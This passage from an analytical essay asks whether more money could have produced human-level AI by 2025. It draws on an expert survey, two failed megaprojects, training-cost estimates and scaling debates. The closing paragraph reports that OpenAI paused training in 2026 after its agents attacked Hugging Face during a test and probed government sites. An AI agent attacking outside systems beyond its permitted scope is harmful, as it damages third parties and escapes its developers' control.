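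Goertzel and colleagues thought these answers were probably sincere, since the respondents would have been among the first to benefit from more funding. But someone who thinks a small group is close to the answer has little reason to ask for billions, and many respondents were optimistic. In Goertzel and colleagues' chart of forecasts assuming no new funding, 42% of respondents expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years.

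The respondents also had different methods in mind from the ones that later worked. The survey listed neural networks, probability theory, hand-coded knowledge and several other approaches, and none had strong support from more than a few people. Most favoured a design that combined many approaches. Researchers first have to work out how the parts of such a design fit together, and extra computers help only a little. With a large neural network, a developer can turn money into computation almost directly. The survey is therefore good evidence that money was not the main obstacle to the designs of 2009, but much weaker evidence about the neural networks of 2025.

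A gain of a few years can also matter a great deal when there is a deadline. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2028 would, with a three-year gain, have expected it in 2025. But the median respondent gave the Turing test an even chance of being passed only by 2040, so moving that date three years earlier would still have left it well after 2025.

Baum and colleagues report that the experts they surveyed were especially sceptical of concentrating funding in relatively few approaches, and several recommended modest grants to a variety of groups. These views are compatible with Goertzel's complaint that he could not raise $5 million a year. In *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), he wrote that massively more funding would probably speed up his work, but he asked only for the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress.

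### Two projects that had money

Several respondents cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a well-funded effort that failed because it followed a single approach. The Japanese government announced it in 1982 as a ten-year campaign to build a machine that could think, talk and respond to spoken commands. The Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) described the original plan as a multibillion-dollar effort on the scale of the American Moon landings.

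The project received much less than that. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. That is about $42 million a year, more than eight times what Goertzel later asked for (my calculation, not adjusted for inflation).

The project's leaders first showed their machine in the United States in 1989. It was the size of two refrigerators and did not talk. It had 16 processors, and the team said a 64-processor version was too heavy to ship. The original plan had been for 1,000 processors. The leaders acknowledged they had not made the advances in AI they had expected, and said their main goal was now parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. American computer scientists at the demonstration were impressed, and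 one thought the project was largely on track.

Three years later the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June 1992 New York Times report that blamed the choice of technology. The project had committed to logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives conclusions from them. That looked wise in 1982, but by 1992 the computer industry had gone in another direction. A larger budget might have paid for the missing processors, but they would have run the same kind of software.

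The Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023, began with an even bolder promise. In July 2009, its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, told an audience that he would simulate the human brain in a computer within ten years. According to Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises*, he added that his team would then send a hologram to talk to them. A working simulation of a whole brain would presumably have been a form of human-level AI, although Markram presented it mainly as a way to understand the brain.

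The Human Brain Project was supposed to receive €1 billion. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that it got €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, written for the European Commission by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), describes the whole €607 million as EU funding. Scientific American is probably right, since the project's own *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* states that the total includes contributions from partners.

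The roughly 500 scientists who took part never simulated a whole brain. They made 3D maps of about 200 brain regions and a detailed map of one part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory, with around 5 million neurons. The human brain has about 20,000 times as many (own arithmetic). Pipa and colleagues still called the project's results impressive and found that it had exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets. They were judging it mainly as an effort to build shared databases and software for brain research, a much easier goal than the one Markram had announced.

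Some of the project's difficulties weren't scientific. Its leaders cut much of the research on cognition in 2014, 18 laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. But according to Futurism's *Oversold Science*, the underlying problem was that scientists knew too little about the brain to rebuild it. The neuroscientist Anne Churchland said that she could do her work with models of hundreds of thousands of neurons, and that it wasn't clear what 70 billion would add. The €393 million that never arrived could have paid for more experiments, but a larger computer would have left the same gaps in knowledge.

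Both projects support the survey respondents' fear that a large budget would commit researchers to one approach too early. They are weaker evidence about what a much larger sum could have done. The Human Brain Project's entire ten-year budget was about $670 million, less than OpenAI spent on research and development in two weeks of 2025 (own arithmetic). Neither project aimed to train large neural networks on text, so their failure doesn't show that spending the same money on that approach would have failed.

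### Training GPT-4 in 2010

Another way to separate money from knowledge is to ask what a rich developer in 2010 would have paid for a system that developers are known to have built later. In the cost model of Cottier and colleagues, price-performance improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. Going back in time, GPT-4's amortised cost of $40 million and its hardware price of $800 million therefore both rise by a factor of

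10^(0.14 × years).

The chips OpenAI probably used came out in 2020, ten years after Goertzel drew up his budget, and OpenAI finished the run in 2022. The factor is 25 over ten years and 48 over twelve. In 2010, the run would therefore have cost $1 billion to $2 billion on an amortised basis, and the machines would have cost $20 billion to $40 billion to buy (own arithmetic).

On this estimate, Apple could have bought the machines with the $51 billion it held that year, but it would have risked most of that money on a method nobody had tested.

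The estimate is probably too low. The 0.14 rate comes from chips working with 32-bit numbers. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so developers now train them mostly with shorter numbers, and newer chips have special circuits that handle those much faster. Cottier and colleagues note that counting these one-time improvements would make the rate faster, but they did not estimate by how much. If shorter numbers made the later chips ten times as productive, the machines would have cost $200 billion to $400 billion in 2010 (own arithmetic), compared with the $123 billion that Apple, Microsoft and Google together held.

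Nvidia's figures suggest an even higher price. *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021) cites Jensen Huang's 2018 statement that AI hardware had become 25 times better in five years. At that rate, hardware would improve by a factor of roughly 600 to 2,300 over ten to twelve years, and the machines would have cost $500 billion to $1.8 trillion (own arithmetic). This estimate is probably too high, because Turchin attributes most of the gain to improvements across hardware and software rather than to more computation per dollar.

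Connecting the machines would have been another problem. At about $30,000 per installed chip, $800 million buys roughly 27,000 chips. The lowest 2010 estimate, $20 billion, would have bought about 670,000 at that price, or more if chips were cheaper (own arithmetic). OpenAI did not train a model on more than 100,000 chips until 2026.

A buyer in 2010 also could not have ordered GPT-4's design, the transformer, which is a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at the same time, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Researchers in 2010 also lacked the later measurements of how steadily language models improve as developers add computation and text, so they had little reason to expect that a run of this size would be worth its price. A few billion dollars of experiments might have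 led to the transformer sooner, but its inventors may have needed the results of the years in between, in which case more computers in 2010 would have made little difference.

Even a copy of GPT-4 would have fallen far short of human-level AI, since METR found that GPT-4 could complete half of the tasks that take a person 3.5 minutes. Someone who blames money could best reply that a company that trained an equivalent in 2011 would have had about 14 years to improve on it by the end of 2025, while other developers had less than three years after GPT-4's release. But the company would have needed the design in 2011, and no budget could have guaranteed that.

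### Where the growth since 2012 came from

The largest training runs use vastly more computation than they did in 2012. Developers can increase the computation in a run by spending more, or by getting more for each dollar. The two multiply each other, so their growth rates add up when expressed in orders of magnitude:

growth in computation = growth in spending + growth in price-performance.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. Adding 0.14 for better hardware gives 0.52 for the growth in computing power used, so about 73% of that growth came from spending (own arithmetic). Training runs also became about 1.2 times as long each year, so about a fifth of the growth in cost paid for longer runs rather than more chips (own arithmetic).

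The split is similar in other periods. The percentages in the table are this report's own calculations, and each is a share of the growth measured in orders of magnitude. The first row combines OpenAI's estimate of a 300,000-fold rise after 2012, which Turchin cites, with Huang's figure for hardware. The last row uses Epoch AI's figures for GPT-3 and Grok 4.

| Period | Growth in computation | From spending | From better hardware |
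|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to about 2017 | 300,000-fold | 12,000-fold (74%) | 25-fold (26%) |
| 2016 to 2023 | 3.3-fold a year | 2.4-fold a year (73%) | 1.4-fold a year (27%) |
| GPT-3 (2020) to Grok 4 (2025) | 1,600-fold | 250-fold (75%) | 6-fold (25%) |

The close agreement is partly luck, because each row has a weakness. Huang's figure is not a measure of price, and the estimate for Grok 4 may be closer to a rental bill than the estimate for GPT-3 is. The middle row also leaves out the shorter number formats. Epoch AI measured fivefold growth in computation a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude. If better use of hardware explains the whole difference between that and 0.52, the share of growth from spending falls to 54% (own arithmetic). Spending was still the largest source of growth, and the companies largely controlled how fast spending grew.

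Better methods also reduced the computation needed for a given result. If they cut it threefold a year, as Epoch AI measured, they account for about 48% of the progress, spending for 38% and hardware for 14%. These shares depend heavily on the rate of improvement, which is disputed. At the 1.7-fold rate that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers, methods account for 31%, and at the highest estimate, 60-fold, they account for 77% (own arithmetic). All these splits understate what spending achieved, because researchers find better methods partly through experiments that cost money.

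These rates suggest how much sooner a bigger budget could have produced results. GPT-3 cost about $2 million to train in 2020. A run a hundred times as expensive would have used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than training GPT-4 took two years later. Google could easily have afforded such a run, which would have cost $200 million, or about 1% of its 2017 research and development budget (own arithmetic). The resulting model would probably have been worse than GPT-4, because OpenAI used those two years to improve its methods and data, but it might well have been much better than GPT-3.

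When computation grows fivefold a year, a developer with a hundred times the usual budget is 2.9 years ahead of the trend. If methods also improve threefold a year, the same budget puts it only 1.7 years ahead, because everyone else catches up faster (own arithmetic). Both figures assume the developer can find enough chips and nothing else slows it down. The figures are close to the few years the 2009 respondents expected from a huge increase in funding, although they had different methods and reasons in mind.

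Unwillingness to spend therefore delayed AI in the 2010s, probably by years rather than decades, because making up each further year requires multiplying the budget again.

### Whether enough money would be sufficient now

Some people, including the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, think that developers already know how to build human-level AI and need only the money to do it. Windows Central's *AI safety researcher says it's no longer a question of how long* quotes him as saying, "If you have enough money to buy enough compute, you can build it today." He admitted that the cost would be insane, because the developer would have to buy all the computing power in the world.

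The claim is almost impossible to refute without a figure, but the biological anchors give some idea of what that figure might be. Windows Central compares Yampolskiy's idea with a reported plan by Sam Altman to spend $7 trillion on chip factories and data centres, though OpenAI denied having immediate plans for investments of that size. At GPT-4's price per FLOP and with the methods of late 2025, $7 trillion would cover the hardware for Cotra's short-horizon network, at about $2.5 trillion, but not the medium-horizon run, at $200 trillion (own arithmetic).

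Many researchers doubt that current methods would produce human-level AI, however far they were scaled up. Ticong (2025), in *Billions of Dollars Wasted?*, reports a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of AI researchers considered AGI an unrealistic goal with existing transformer-based technology. These researchers may still expect AGI from other methods.

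The November 2025 essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* develops this view in detail. It puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well below one in a thousand, because general intelligence requires learning quickly from little experience. Its main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. After studying many human games, AlphaStar played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar did.

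According to the essay, developers cannot make up for such slow learning with more computation. It cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that repeating the growth so far in reinforcement learning for language models would take a million new data centres and five times as much electricity as the world generates in a year. Many skills also have little data for a model to learn from. For example, almost no recordings of psychotherapy exist because of privacy rules. And in jobs where conditions keep changing, a model that learns slowly would always be out of date.

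The argument is stronger on some points than others. AlphaStar practised an enormous amount, but a developer needs to train a program only once and can then copy it, so slow learning doesn't necessarily make the finished system useless. Ord's calculation assumes that methods won't become more efficient, but they have been improving every year. The essay also claims that no language model has ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, but it was written before OpenAI reported original mathematics in 2026, some of which remains unsettled. The difficulty of adapting to new situations better explains what happened in 2025, when agents failed nearly all the freelance projects despite their skill at exams.

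Yampolskiy and his critics could both be right about the methods of 2025 if those methods could produce human-level AI, but only at a price nobody can pay. Evidence from $500 million training runs can't show whether a method would work at that price or never work at all. The difference hardly matters for the deadline, because nobody could have bought all the world's computing power by the end of 2025. Its owners were using it and had no reason to sell. Any affordable route to human-level AI would have required better methods as well as more money.

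### Inputs that take time to buy

Even with unlimited money, a developer would have had to wait for some of what it needed. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a new one takes years to build and equip. Until it opens, a developer that spends more mostly outbids other buyers for the same chips. Employers also compete for the same researchers. Turchin reports that the chip shortage of 2020 and 2021 affected the price and availability of computation. Altman's reported plan would have involved 36 factories and taken many years, so even if investors had supplied $7 trillion in 2024, little of the new capacity would have been ready by the end of 2025.

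Electricity causes similar delays, because power stations and grid connections take years to approve and build. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion. If Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had put all $410 billion of their 2025 capital expenditure into these centres, they would have needed about 11 gigawatts (own arithmetic), roughly the output of 11 large nuclear reactors. Developers can avoid some of the delay by building their own gas turbines or choosing sites with spare power, but those options are limited too.

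Experiments take time as well, particularly when each depends on the result of the last. GPT-4's final run took about 95 days. A developer doing runs of that length one after another could have completed only 19 from the beginning of 2021 to the end of 2025 (own arithmetic). More money would have let it do many runs at once, or shorten each by using more chips, up to the point where exchanging data between chips takes too much of the time. Researchers would still have had to wait for a result before they could learn from it. In practice, developers used their growing budgets to make runs larger, and the runs became longer.

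Developers have also paused training for safety reasons. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The following month, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) that the company had paused training again and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI had the money and chips to continue but lacked a reliable way to control its agents. These pauses came too late, however, to explain why nobody had built human-level AI by the end of 2025.
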